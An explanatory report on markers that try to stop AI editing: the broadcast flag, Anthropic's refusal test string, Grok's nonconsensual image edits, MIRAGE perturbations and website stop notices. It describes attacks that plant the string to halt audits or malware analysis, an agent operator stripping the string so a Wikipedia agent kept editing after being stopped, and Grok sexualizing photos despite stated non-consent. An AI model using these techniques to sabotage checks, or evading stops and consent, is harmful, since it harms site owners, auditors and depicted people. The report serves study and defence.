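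The FCC argued that its rule met the first condition because the statute defines radio communication to include the "apparatus" for receiving it. The D.C. Circuit agreed that a television is such an apparatus, but only while it is receiving a broadcast. The flag restricted what the owner could do with a programme after it arrived, without affecting its reception or how it looked, and by then, in the court's view, no communication was taking place. The rule therefore failed the first condition, and the judges didn't need to consider the second.

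The line is arguably not so clean, since a television can send a programme to another device while the broadcast is still coming in. But the judges worried about how much the FCC's argument would let it regulate. If the agency could regulate any device that receives broadcasts, at any time and for any purpose, it would have authority over much of the electronics industry. The FCC's own lawyers acknowledged that it had never claimed such a power over receivers in the seventy years since the statute was passed.

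Two later statutes supported the court's reading. In 1962 Congress let the FCC require televisions to receive all broadcast channels, and in 1982 it let the agency set standards for how well home electronics resist radio interference. Neither law would have been necessary if the FCC already had general authority over receivers.

The ruling was about who may impose such a rule, so a legislature could still pass one, as some American lawmakers have proposed for 3D printers. The organizations had also argued that the flag conflicted with copyright law and that the FCC hadn't justified it properly, but the court didn't rule on either argument.

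### An untested mandate

The mandate failed for lack of legal authority before it took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced copying. It can't be counted as a protective marker that worked or that people evaded.

The FCC had concluded that without protection, studios would keep their best programmes off free television. That danger seems to have been smaller than the FCC thought. The United States finished switching to digital television in 2009 with no flag requirement in force, and the big networks went on broadcasting popular series and major sports in high definition. Some programmes did move to cable and the internet, but those services also offered subscription income, so the move is weak evidence that studios feared piracy.

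Congress could have given the agency the authority it lacked. A U.S. Senate hearing on whether to do so opened with remarks that included the fact that manufacturers had already begun developing devices that complied with the rule. In May 2006 Senator Ted Stevens put a version of the flag into a large communications bill. Senator John Sununu tried and failed to remove it in committee that June, but the bill lapsed at the end of the year without passing. The bill dealt with many other subjects, so its failure is weak evidence of what Congress thought of the flag.

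The FCC finally deleted the rules in August 2011, more than six years after the court had ruled against them.

### Windows Media Center obeys anyway

Even without the mandate, software stopped some viewers from recording shows. In May 2008, users of Windows Vista's Media Center, Microsoft's program for watching and recording television, found that it wouldn't record certain NBC shows, including *American Gladiators* and *Medium*. Microsoft confirmed that the program obeyed the broadcast flag, and a spokesperson said it followed "rules set forth by the FCC".

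The court had thrown out the rules for receivers three years earlier, so Microsoft had no legal duty to refuse these recordings. The refusal also went further than those rules would have required. The FCC had promised that viewers could still record flagged programmes, and in 2004 it had approved Microsoft's own protection system as one way to do so. Media Center could presumably have complied fully with the old mandate by making a protected recording, but it blocked people who only wanted to watch a programme later in the evening.

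Microsoft's motives aren't clear. It may have built in the response to the flag when it expected the mandate to survive and then left it there, or it may have wanted good relations with studios and broadcasters. Either way, a large company voluntarily honoured a marker against its own customers' interests, which slightly weakens the argument that companies do so only when they have to. But this was one brief episode involving one product, and people could use other recording software that ignored the flag.

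Customers learned of the refusal only when it blocked them, as with Photoshop's banknote detector. Media Center users could record NBC's programmes until the network sent the flag. An AI developer could similarly include a detector years before anyone used the marker.

### Encryption in the new standard

American broadcasters have since found a method that needs no mandate on receivers. Since 2017 the FCC has let stations broadcast in a newer standard called ATSC 3.0, or NextGen TV, and many encrypt these broadcasts. A receiver needs a key to show the picture. To get one, its manufacturer must accept the terms of the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a body set up by broadcasters, and those terms limit what the receiver may do with the programme.

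A television without a key can't show an encrypted programme at all, whereas one that ignored the broadcast flag would have received every programme and done more with it than competing sets. Encryption therefore lets broadcasters impose compliance and robustness rules on manufacturers by contract, without needing the authority that the FCC lacked in 2005.

The FCC's main objection to encryption in 2003 was that it would make existing televisions useless. This objection mattered less with ATSC 3.0, because older televisions couldn't receive it anyway and the FCC required stations to keep an unencrypted broadcast in the old standard. In October 2025, the agency proposed letting stations drop the older broadcasts and asked for comments on encrypting free television. The timetable was still undecided the following autumn. *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies*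 (Winslow, 2026) described an analysis that compared an early target date, a later one and no required date.

Once the old broadcasts are gone, viewers whose equipment can't decrypt the new ones will lose those channels. Much of the argument in 2026 was about emergency alerts. Weigel Broadcasting, which owns television stations, said NextGen TV threatened the alert system. According to *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (Winslow, 2026), A3SA replied that the problem was how two devices had implemented the protection. Both could be right, because a device that handles encryption badly wouldn't have this problem with an unencrypted broadcast.

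That autumn SiliconDust, which makes boxes that receive television and send it over a home network, wanted stations to switch off encryption during a nationwide test of the alert system. It told the FCC that stations had enough time and the technical ability to do so (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). The AWARN Alliance, which promotes emergency alerts over the new standard, called the request "inappropriate" (Kurz, 2026, *AWARN*). Afterwards SiliconDust said that most encrypted services had stayed encrypted during the test and only three had removed encryption (Radio & Television Business Report, 2026, *Silicondust*). SiliconDust has a commercial interest in the matter, but the episode suggests that most broadcasters wouldn't give up control even for a short public-safety test.

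Encryption offers much less protection to someone who posts a photograph publicly. She could share it only with friends through a service that requires a password, much as a broadcaster gives keys only to approved receivers. But if she wants strangers to see it on ordinary phones and computers, those devices have to decrypt it, and any viewer can upload a screenshot to an AI editor. She then has to rely on a marker that survives in the screenshot and on a developer that chooses to check for it.

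## The test string that made Claude stop

For a few months in early 2026, anyone with a website could add one line of text to a page and make Claude stop when it read that page. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, had published the line to help programmers test their software. Website owners didn't have to persuade the company to build in a refusal because it had already done so.

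### A tool for programmers

Claude can send an answer in pieces while it is still generating the rest, which programmers call streaming. Since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have checked the stream and can cut it off if they find something that breaks Anthropic's rules. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the customer's software then has any text that had already arrived and a code meaning "refusal", but no message to show the user. The software has to remove or change the part of the conversation that caused the refusal, or Claude will keep refusing.

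Programmers needed a way to check that their software could handle these refusals. A forbidden request would be a poor test, because a classifier might block it one day and let a slightly different version through the next. By September 2025 Anthropic was offering them a test string to use "as your prompt" instead. The results fit a simple search for that exact text, which gives the same answer every time.

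The string is a label in plain English followed by 64 hexadecimal digits. There are $16^{64}$ possible endings, or about $10^{77}$, so nobody will type the right one by accident. This makes the string much less likely than GuardDoor's autoencoder trace to trigger a refusal unintentionally. But anyone could copy the string from Anthropic's website, and Claude stopped no matter who had placed it.

### Website owners find another use

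Word of the string spread in January 2026, when Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, wrote that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's own documentation page and asking what the page was was apparently enough to make Claude stop. A programmer who wanted Claude's help with that page would have got a false refusal.

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who blogs as Aphyr, had been getting a lot of spam written by language models. He put the string on every page of his blog. When he asked Claude about one of his test pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it.

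Kingsbury's tests also showed two limits. When asked about a page, Claude often used a stored copy shared with other users instead of downloading the page again. He had to keep inventing new page addresses to get a fresh result, and he expected the string to take a few days to affect his existing pages. The string also worked only when he formatted it as computer code. Claude seemed to ignore it in an ordinary paragraph or in the page's header. Kingsbury gave no reason, but programs that convert web pages to plain text for a model often drop the header, and some add a backslash before every underscore in ordinary text but not in code. The string contains many underscores, so a converter like that would have broken an exact match.

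The string had no known effect on other companies' models, so a spammer whom Claude refused could switch to a different chatbot. The owner of another site that carried the string, cerement, found no sign of useful equivalents for those models. The owner also suggested that programmers paste the string into a file that Claude's coding tool reads for instructions. The string could not keep a page out of a collection of training data, which is what many publishers use robots.txt for. It could only stop Claude from working with a page once Claude had read it.

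### The agent on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, Wikipedia volunteers noticed that a new account called TomWikiAssist was adding articles that read like AI writing. The account belonged to an AI agent running on Claude, and Wikipedia prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, an editor used the string as a kill switch, and the agent stopped. Another editor then blocked the account.

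clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack*, which the agent itself generated, describes the same event from the agent's side. It reports that somebody had put the string on the account's talk page, where editors leave messages. The agent ran on a schedule, and each run that fetched the page ended without an error message. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, not that its software was broken. Removing Wikipedia from the agent's list of tasks didn't help. Finding the cause took twelve hours, and the operator then also had to clear the agent's saved context, because earlier runs had left the string there.

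About a week after the block, an editor tried the string again, and this time the agent replied with a complaint about the editor's conduct. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reported that the kill switch didn't work, which is true only of this second attempt. An editor who searched the operator's public code found evidence that it had changed between the two attempts, and clawtom confirms that by the second, the code replaced the string before the text reached Claude.

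The agent also proposed a filter for everyone who used NanoClaw, the open-source program it ran on, to remove the string from web pages and search results before Claude received them. In *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook*, clawtom (2026) credited the filter with catching the string in the Wikipedia attack. A reviewer found that this first version did nothing, because NanoClaw discarded the cleaned text and passed on the original. A corrected version followed the next day. The operator's separate change therefore better explains why the second attempt failed.

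The reviewer also worried that people could get past the filter by changing a few capitals or adding spaces. That may not have mattered much, since an altered string would probably not have stopped Claude. An exact marker is easy both to detect and to filter out, because software only has to look for one fixed string.

Clawdbot, another agent program, later renamed OpenClaw, had a similar filter. Its source code, which appears in a coding session on Traces, replaced the underscores in the string's label with spaces before sending a user's message to an Anthropic model. The filter covered only the current message, so it wouldn't have protected an agent from the string on a web page. Users could easily have extended it.

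Claude is a closed model, and Anthropic kept full control of the refusal, but the operator got round it because his own software determined what text Claude received. Removing a known line of text takes one command and leaves the rest of the page intact, whereas removing a hidden watermark from a photograph takes some skill and may damage the picture.

### Poisoned documents and malware

The string was more dangerous to people who didn't know about it. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, listed the places where an attacker could put it: a form on a website, a company wiki, a support ticket, or a log file that an AI tool reads to diagnose a fault. In any of these places, the string could stop a Claude-based service that didn't filter its input, and the attacker needed only a way to send the company some text.

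Suppose a shop uses Claude to sort its customers' emails, and one customer includes the string in a complaint about a late parcel. If the software handles each email separately, only that email goes unsorted. But if it keeps all the day's emails in one conversation, every later request includes the string, and sorting stops until somebody finds and deletes the email. Software that looks up several documents for each question has a similar weakness. If one document in a hundred contained the string and the software added 20 random documents to each request, about 18% of requests would fail.

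In some cases the attacker wanted the refusal itself. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Lukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, pointed out that when a company uses a model to run automated audits, a string hidden in a submitted document or source code could end the audit before any checks ran. The system might then record the audit as finished. He advised companies to treat such a stop as an incomplete assessment and repeat the check by another method. Frichette similarly warned that users of a shared service could deliberately halt the bot that was supposed to check whether they followed the service's rules.

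Moratti predicted in January that someone would put the string in malicious software to prevent analysis, and Frichette later reported that this had happened. Attackers don't depend on this string, though. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, described spyware that carried other text meant to provoke a refusal, and noted that conventional scanning methods still worked.

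This is a severe case of the forged marker problem. An attacker who copies a refusal string could disable a security check and might benefit directly, whereas banknote rings on a cheque are at worst a nuisance.

### Anthropic drops the string

A reader of Kingsbury's blog had given Anthropic about two days to remove the string from its documentation, but the removal took longer. By 2 May 2026 a Hacker News user had tried the string on Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the model carried on and could repeat it back. By 13 May the string was gone from the documentation page, then titled *Streaming refusals*. Frichette marked his article as out of date that month, writing that Anthropic had patched the behaviour.

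Anthropic is not known to have explained the change. Sabotage was a good reason to retire the string, but Anthropic may also have done so while rebuilding its refusal system, which has changed a lot since. The November 2026 version of its *Handle streaming refusals* doesn't include a test string or mention that one existed. Refusals now come with details that can include a policy category and a short explanation, which might have saved the Wikipedia agent's operator some of those twelve hours. The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyber harm and biological harm, but none covers a request from the owner of the content. Customers can also set refused requests to retry automatically on another Claude model, so a refusal triggered by a marker would have to apply to every model in the chain.

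A commenter in Tildes' *Blocking Claude* suggested a narrower fix, in which Anthropic could honour the string in a prompt that the customer's software submits but ignore it in material that Claude fetches with a tool. Programmers could have kept testing, and the talk page trick would have failed. The string on Kingsbury's blog would also have stopped working, because a web page is fetched material whether its owner or a saboteur put the string there. The fix would not have helped the shop in the example, because its software pastes customers' emails straight into the prompt.

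In the same Hacker News discussion, several people reported that another piece of text, a short label associated with OpenClaw, made Claude's coding tool disconnect or charge them extra when it appeared in a project's edit history. Others couldn't reproduce this. Commenters immediately suggested that programmers who dislike AI could plant the label in their projects. One thought anyone who used AI on a project that had asked them not to would deserve the result. Another compared the idea to the digital locks on films and music, and a third asked about people who only wanted AI to help them understand the code.

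They were arguing about what a content owner may forbid, and a fixed string can't settle that. It also can't show whether the owner or a stranger put it there.

### Signed and registered markers

A digital signature could deal with copying. An issuer would sign each marker with a secret key, and the developer would check the signature with a matching public key. The signature would have to cover more than the marker itself, since a saboteur could otherwise copy a signed marker from Kingsbury's blog into a support ticket. Suppose it covers the page's web address $d$, a fingerprint $h$ of its text and an expiry date $t$. The detector would then stop Claude only if

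$$\mathrm{Verify}_K(s;\,d,h,t)=1,\quad \text{source}=d,\quad H(\text{page})=h,\quad \text{today}\le t$$

where $K$ is the issuer's public key, $s$ is the signature and $H$ is the function that computes fingerprints. In the support ticket, the copied marker would fail the second and third conditions.

Anthropic already makes a comparable check for a different purpose. Its service gives customers an encrypted record of Claude's reasoning, which they send back as the conversation continues. If the instructions, tools or messages sent with the record differ from those that produced it, the service returns an error.

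Signed markers would be harder to operate. When a customer's program fetches a page, Anthropic has to rely on that program to report the correct address. The page's fingerprint would change if the program converted the page to plain text or if someone added a comment under a blog post, so the issuer might have to sign the address alone. Signing the address would be little use for photographs, because the stranger in the wedding example uploads a saved copy. A photograph's fingerprint would also have to stay the same after compression and cropping, and an ordinary cryptographic fingerprint does not.

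Somebody also has to decide who may have a marker. This is fairly easy for websites, since the companies that issue security certificates already check automatically that an applicant controls a site. But a Wikipedia volunteer doesn't control Wikipedia, so the editor who stopped the agent would have needed the site's operator to request a marker. No such automatic check exists for photographs.

A registry would avoid some of these problems. Kingsbury could register his blog's address, and the developer would look up each page's address before giving its text to Claude. The page would need no visible marker for other people to copy, and the lookup would also work for stored copies. If someone abused a registration, the registry could cancel it without affecting anyone else. But an agent program that fetches its own pages could skip the lookup, just as NanoClaw's operator stripped the string.

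Even genuine markers could cause trouble if they ended the whole conversation. An attacker can register a website, obtain a valid marker for it and lure other people's agents there. It would be safer for Claude to skip the marked page, tell the user and continue with the rest of the task. That would have spared the shop most of its trouble, but an auditor or a malware scanner can't safely skip a document because its author asked. The developer would need to exempt such uses and prevent other customers from claiming the exemption. The original string took little effort to support because Anthropic did none of this checking.

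## How commercial image editors treat marked photographs

The line that stopped Claude was text on a web page, but many AI models can also read words and logos in a picture. Photo agencies already use markers of this kind. They print a name or logo across the preview pictures on their websites to discourage people from using them without paying. People call these marks watermarks too, although anyone can see them.

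### Stock-photo watermarks

In March 2025, users found that the image features of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash would erase watermarks on request. eWeek's *Google’s Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos* reported that the model also filled in the picture behind the logo, though it sometimes worked poorly on transparent or very large marks. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks* reported that removal failed on several pictures in the site's own small test. Google had labelled the model experimental and opened it to more users only the week before.

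Gemini also added a small blue diamond in the corner and an invisible SynthID watermark. A customer could therefore upload a picture with an agency's marker and get back one with Google's tracing marks instead.

eWeek contrasted Gemini with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did not allow watermark removal. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could only write text, so it had no edited picture to withhold, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o's own image generator until later that month.

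Those models also declined a specific request, to remove the watermark. They might well have made the sky bluer for a user who left the logo alone, even though the picture carried a marker.

Google and OpenAI have both replaced their image models since then, and it is unclear how the leading editors treat visible watermarks in late 2026. Agencies can't rely on these editors to protect their photos anyway, because websites that erase stock-photo watermarks already existed in 2025.

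### Telling Grok that nobody had consented

A plainer marker would be a statement that the person in the picture doesn't agree to the edit. In December 2025, X added a button for editing other people's pictures with Grok. Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025) reported that users could only ask others not to edit their pictures, for example in their profile. PetaPixel reported that some users suggested posting photographs as GIFs, which didn't show the button but somewhat reduced the quality. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that artists use to spoil their pictures as training data, didn't stop these edits.

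The OECD, in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), dates the surge of sexualized pictures to between 29 December and 9 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million comes to about 11,000 an hour. Social Media Today reports that Bloomberg put the rate at about 6,700 an hour at one stage, so the Center and Bloomberg must have counted differently.

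Elon Musk, who owns X, at first resisted calls to restrict Grok and suggested they were politically motivated. But on 14 January, X said Grok's account on the platform would no longer make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", as Molla reported in *X says it’s stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*. The company also limited image generation and editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers, but Molla, who didn't subscribe, could still edit a picture while working on the story.

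Nine reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told it that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the test, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the numbers. Grok made a picture of one man in a bikini after a reporter wrote that he was a shy colleague who wouldn't like to see himself in one, and that the picture was for a joke around the office.

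In the first batch in mid-January, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second batch in late January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything in between, and with so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be due to chance.

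Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases, once citing the lack of "explicit consent". The other failures included generic error messages and pictures of a different, apparently invented person. Grok could therefore sometimes take consent into account, but not reliably.

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. ChatGPT objected to editing someone's image without consent, especially when the edit changed their clothing. These results don't show that the three honour a stated refusal of consent, because they might have declined to sexualize a photograph of a real person anyway. Testing this would require asking for a harmless edit, such as a bluer sky, and adding that the man in the picture doesn't want it changed.

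The test also gave Grok a warning that it would rarely get in practice, because the person asking for the edit supplied it. A stranger who wanted to misuse the wedding photograph would have no reason to include the warning. The woman's objection therefore has to be in the picture itself or in a record that the editor checks.

### The switch on X

In a letter to X, thirty-five American attorneys general demanded, among other things, that all users be able to control whether Grok can edit their content (DC Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*). X later added a switch that lets people block some Grok edits of what they upload. X didn't announce the feature, and nobody outside the company knows whether the letter prompted it.

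In *X says you can block Grok from editing your photos*, Weatherbed tested X's switch for The Verge. She found it behind two icons in the upload menu of the iPhone app. It didn't appear when she uploaded pictures through the website or for pictures already on X. The switch was labelled "block modifications by Grok", but the small print limited this to requests that tag Grok's account in a reply. X had already stopped free users from making those requests, so the switch affected only requests from subscribers.

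Weatherbed posted a picture with the switch on and tried to edit it from other accounts. Tagging Grok no longer worked. But when she held her finger on the picture in the X app, a menu included an option to edit it with Grok, and the Grok app made the changes. She could also edit the picture by saving it, uploading it again to the same thread and tagging Grok there.

The second gap affects any marker that a website stores next to a picture instead of inside it. X could narrow it by keeping a fingerprint of each protected picture and checking new uploads against the list, though cropping or altering a copy enough would change its fingerprint. Separate storage doesn't explain the first gap. One group of companies ran both apps, and X handed the picture directly from one to the other, so it could have passed on the owner's choice too.

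Social Media Today suggested that X might avoid millions of dollars in penalties if it could use the switch to show regulators that users had a choice. That would explain why a company might build a marker and then honour it in so few places.

### Regulators and lawsuits

Governments reacted much faster than they had to printer dots or banknote detectors. By 6 January, Chan (2026) was reporting worldwide criticism in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. On 16 January, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation of these images (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The European Commission opened an investigation ten days later, and Ofcom, the British regulator, was also investigating.

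In June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* on new research showing that users could still make fake nude images after the January changes. The same month, Canada's privacy watchdog concluded that Grok's image tool had broken the country's privacy law, according to a Reuters report that Nasery and colleagues cite. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that xAI was suing a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children.

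More cases followed in November. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, described claims by several people that Grok had made naked images from photographs of them as children. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia alleges that the companies' claims about the January restrictions were false or misleading, because people could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website. Virginia also says that Grok's published instructions included the phrase "assume good intent". The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

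Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies under consumer protection law, and the cases were unresolved in early December. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading people about safeguards. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000. Oregon also makes the broader claim that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice.

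If companies are liable only for misleading promises, a cautious lawyer might advise them not to offer a switch that works in one app and not another, or not to offer one at all. Oregon's broader claim would give them a reason to build safeguards whatever they had promised. Even then, a court might be satisfied with a filter that blocks sexualized pictures of real people. Such a filter wouldn't need protective markers, and it wouldn't block other edits, such as putting the wedding guest in handcuffs.

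### How MIRAGE makes a photograph look forbidden

MIRAGE needs no cooperation from developers, because its perturbations make an editor's existing safety filter mistake a photograph for forbidden content. But developers don't publish their filters, so Nasery and colleagues couldn't compute a perturbation against them directly. Uploading altered versions of a photograph and watching for refusals takes thousands of attempts and costs more than $50 a picture. The team instead used eight public models as stand-ins, hoping that a picture that fools all eight will also fool the unpublished filters.

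They began with the companies' terms of use, looking for material that OpenAI, Google and xAI all prohibit, and settled on sexually explicit content. They collected five pictures and three short texts as examples of it. Most of the eight stand-ins turn a picture into a list of numbers, in such a way that pictures of similar things get similar lists, and several can do the same with text. In its basic form, the method searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

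$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le B}\; \sum_{i=1}^{8}\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{y \in T} \cos\big(F_i(x+\delta),\, F_i(y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $T$ is the set of forbidden examples, $|T|$ is how many there are, and $F_i$ is the $i$-th stand-in. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, so the search pushes the photograph towards the forbidden examples in all the stand-ins at once. One of the eight is a public moderation model that gives a picture a score for how unsafe it is, and there the search simply raises the score. $B$ caps the change to any pixel value, and in the main tests it was 16/255, the same as PhotoGuard's.

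Two additions made a large difference. The stand-ins work on small pictures, often 224 pixels across, so a perturbation computed on a shrunken copy is too coarse for the full-size photograph. Nasery and colleagues therefore also scored 16 random patches at full size, which raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75% with the cap at 8/255. They also randomly cropped, blurred, compressed or flipped the picture during the search, which favours perturbations that survive such changes.

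Marking one 1,024-by-1,024-pixel photograph takes about 15 minutes on a professional graphics card. GuardDoor takes a fraction of a second because the developer does the hard part in advance.

### What the three editors refused

The test used 148 pictures, 100 from a varied collection for testing image editors and 48 high-resolution photographs of people. The requests were innocent. For the photographs of people, it was always to put the person inside an office. Nasery and colleagues reran everything on 10 June 2026, with these results:

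| Method | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, simpler method | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, second method | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| SquareAttack | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| MIRAGE | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

BlurGuard and TDAE are newer perturbation methods designed to carry over to other models. SquareAttack works by trial and error, here against a publicly available OpenAI moderation tool. The table counts refusals for SquareAttack and MIRAGE. The other methods try to spoil the edit, so a Gemini model judged whether it had gone wrong. If anything, this overstates their success, because an editor can also misunderstand a request when the photograph has no perturbation.

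The refusals seem to come from MIRAGE's perturbation, since the same editors refused almost none of the SquareAttack pictures. In a further test, all three editors refused all 48 photographs of people. Most of the 17 pictures that Gemini did not refuse were therefore probably among the varied ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect photographs of people.

The protection is stronger when the owner accepts more noise. On photographs of people, a noise cap of 8/255 gave refusal rates of 90% for GPT-Image-2, 75% for Gemini and 77% for Grok. At 4/255, the rates fell to 50%, 17% and 23%. Nasery and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible but acknowledge that higher caps leave visible artefacts. A photographer selling prints might mind the noise more than someone posting a wedding snapshot.

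### Ways round MIRAGE

The marks survived ordinary handling very well. These are the refusal rates for the 48 photographs of people after different kinds of processing:

| What happened to the photograph first | GPT-Image-2 | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, blur, halving the size or a simulated screenshot | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 90% | 77% | 85% |
| Simulated photograph of a screen | 92% | 83% | 88% |
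| Square crop with more contrast and sharpening | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| Cleaning by an AI editor on the user's own computer | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| MIRAGE's search run in reverse | 8% | 11% | 6% |

The square crop imitates how social networks crop preview pictures, so the wedding photograph could be cropped this way without anyone trying to remove the mark. Most of the protection remains after the crop, whereas cropping and resizing usually stopped the StegaStamp trigger from working.

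A stranger can try more than one editor, though. If the three made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one would accept a cropped photograph would be

$$1 - 0.73 \times 0.77 \times 0.75 \approx 0.58$$

The editors' mistakes probably overlap, because a weak perturbation is weak against all of them. The true figure may therefore be lower, but it can't be below 27%, GPT-Image-2's own acceptance rate.

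The reverse search does far more damage. The attacker takes four public models similar to the owner's stand-ins and computes a second perturbation that moves the photograph away from the forbidden examples. This takes less computing than adding the mark did. The paper's text gives a refusal rate of 12.5% for Gemini and Grok after this attack, slightly higher than the figures in its results table, but the mark is nearly useless at either rate. The attack sometimes alters the person's appearance. If edits that no longer showed the same person count as failures for the attacker, 48% of the photographs remained protected on GPT-Image-2, but only about 15% on Gemini and 13% on Grok. Running the search takes some skill, unless somebody releases it as a program.

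A user can also avoid the commercial editors' filters by making the whole edit with a model on their own computer. Nasery and colleagues tried adding a PhotoGuard-style perturbation against one such model, FLUX, and show examples in which it spoiled the local edit while the commercial editors still refused. They had to know which model the attacker would use.

### Protected photographs or attacks on a filter

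MIRAGE works because these editors can already reject a picture before editing it, whatever the user has asked for. In June, Grok refused 94% of the marked pictures, presumably because its filter classified them as sexual. In January, it had put clothed reporters in bikinis on request. These findings are compatible, because a filter that looks for explicit material in the upload would not stop an ordinary photograph. Reuters used the chatbot, whereas Nasery and colleagues used the API, which may also have had different checks. But xAI had the means to refuse a photograph before editing it.

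Nasery and colleagues think the odds favour the photograph's owner, because a harmful picture does a company much more legal and reputational damage than occasionally refusing an innocent edit, so companies set their filters to refuse too often. This is plausible, especially after the November lawsuits. But companies have tolerated these false refusals only while almost nobody used MIRAGE. If millions of people marked their photographs, customers would run into refusals all the time, and Adobe rejected early banknote detectors because they produced too many false positives. Some customers already resent refusals. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok sent to the US Federal Trade Commission, and the article's headline, *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, quotes one of them.

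The companies can also end the effect at any time by changing their filters, without telling anyone. MIRAGE's success against Grok varied considerably between early and mid-June, and Nasery and colleagues suspect a silent update was the cause. Since the test, xAI has released a new image model, in August, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026), and OpenAI has moved on to ChatGPT Images 2.5. A photograph marked in June may therefore have lost its protection by December.

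None of the three companies is known to have said publicly how it regards such pictures. Their security staff would have good reason to treat them as an attack. Nasery and colleagues mention parallel work, by a team that includes Florian Tramèr, that uses much the same technique for the opposite purpose, to get pictures past moderation so that a model produces forbidden output. If engineers make a filter harder to fool in that way, protective marks will probably work less well too, even if the engineers have nothing against people who want to protect their photographs.

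The false label could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Social networks also screen pictures for pornography, so the site where the woman posts her wedding photograph might remove it. A friend who uploads the marked copy to brighten it might get a warning on his account. Photographs of children are the most worrying case, because the perturbation could make a school portrait look like abuse material, which companies report to the authorities. Nasery and colleagues don't report testing for any of these harms. They did try making pictures look violent instead of sexually explicit, which would avoid the worst of these mistakes, but Gemini then refused only 27% of the photographs of people.

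A company that wanted to respect the owner's wishes would do better to agree on a hidden watermark and check photographs for it. It could then strengthen its filter without removing anyone's protection, and tell the friend that the photograph's owner had asked people not to edit it.

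## Website text that tells AI agents to stop

A site owner can also ask AI agents to stop in ordinary language. The model reads such a notice along with the rest of the page and may or may not act on it. Anthropic's test string, by contrast, seems to have stopped Claude because software searched for one exact line.

Suppose a man asks an agent to collect every lecturer's name, email address and phone number from a university's website so that he can harass them. The agent opens the staff directory, finds a notice telling AI agents to stop, and stops. The university relied on the model's general tendency to follow instructions it reads, so it needed no agreement with the model's developer.

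Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, call this an external kill switch and describe two ways it can fail. The agent may never see the text, which is a failure of delivery, or it may read the text and carry on, which is a failure of compliance. The chance of stopping an agent is therefore

$$P(\text{stop}) = P(\text{delivery}) \times P(\text{compliance} \mid \text{delivery})$$

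If half of all agents read a notice and three-quarters of those obeyed it, the notice would stop about 38% of all agents.

### Getting the notice read

Whether protective text works depends heavily on where it is placed in the page. In *Web Intellectual Property at Risk*, Zhong, Wen and colleagues (2025) put protective text into web pages and then asked chatbots with web search about those pages. With two OpenAI models, text at the top of a page's code worked every time, text in the middle worked in 15–25% of attempts, and text at the bottom worked in 5–10%. Gemini followed the text in 87% of attempts when it was in the body of the page, but never when it was in the metadata, perhaps because Gemini's search tool discards metadata.

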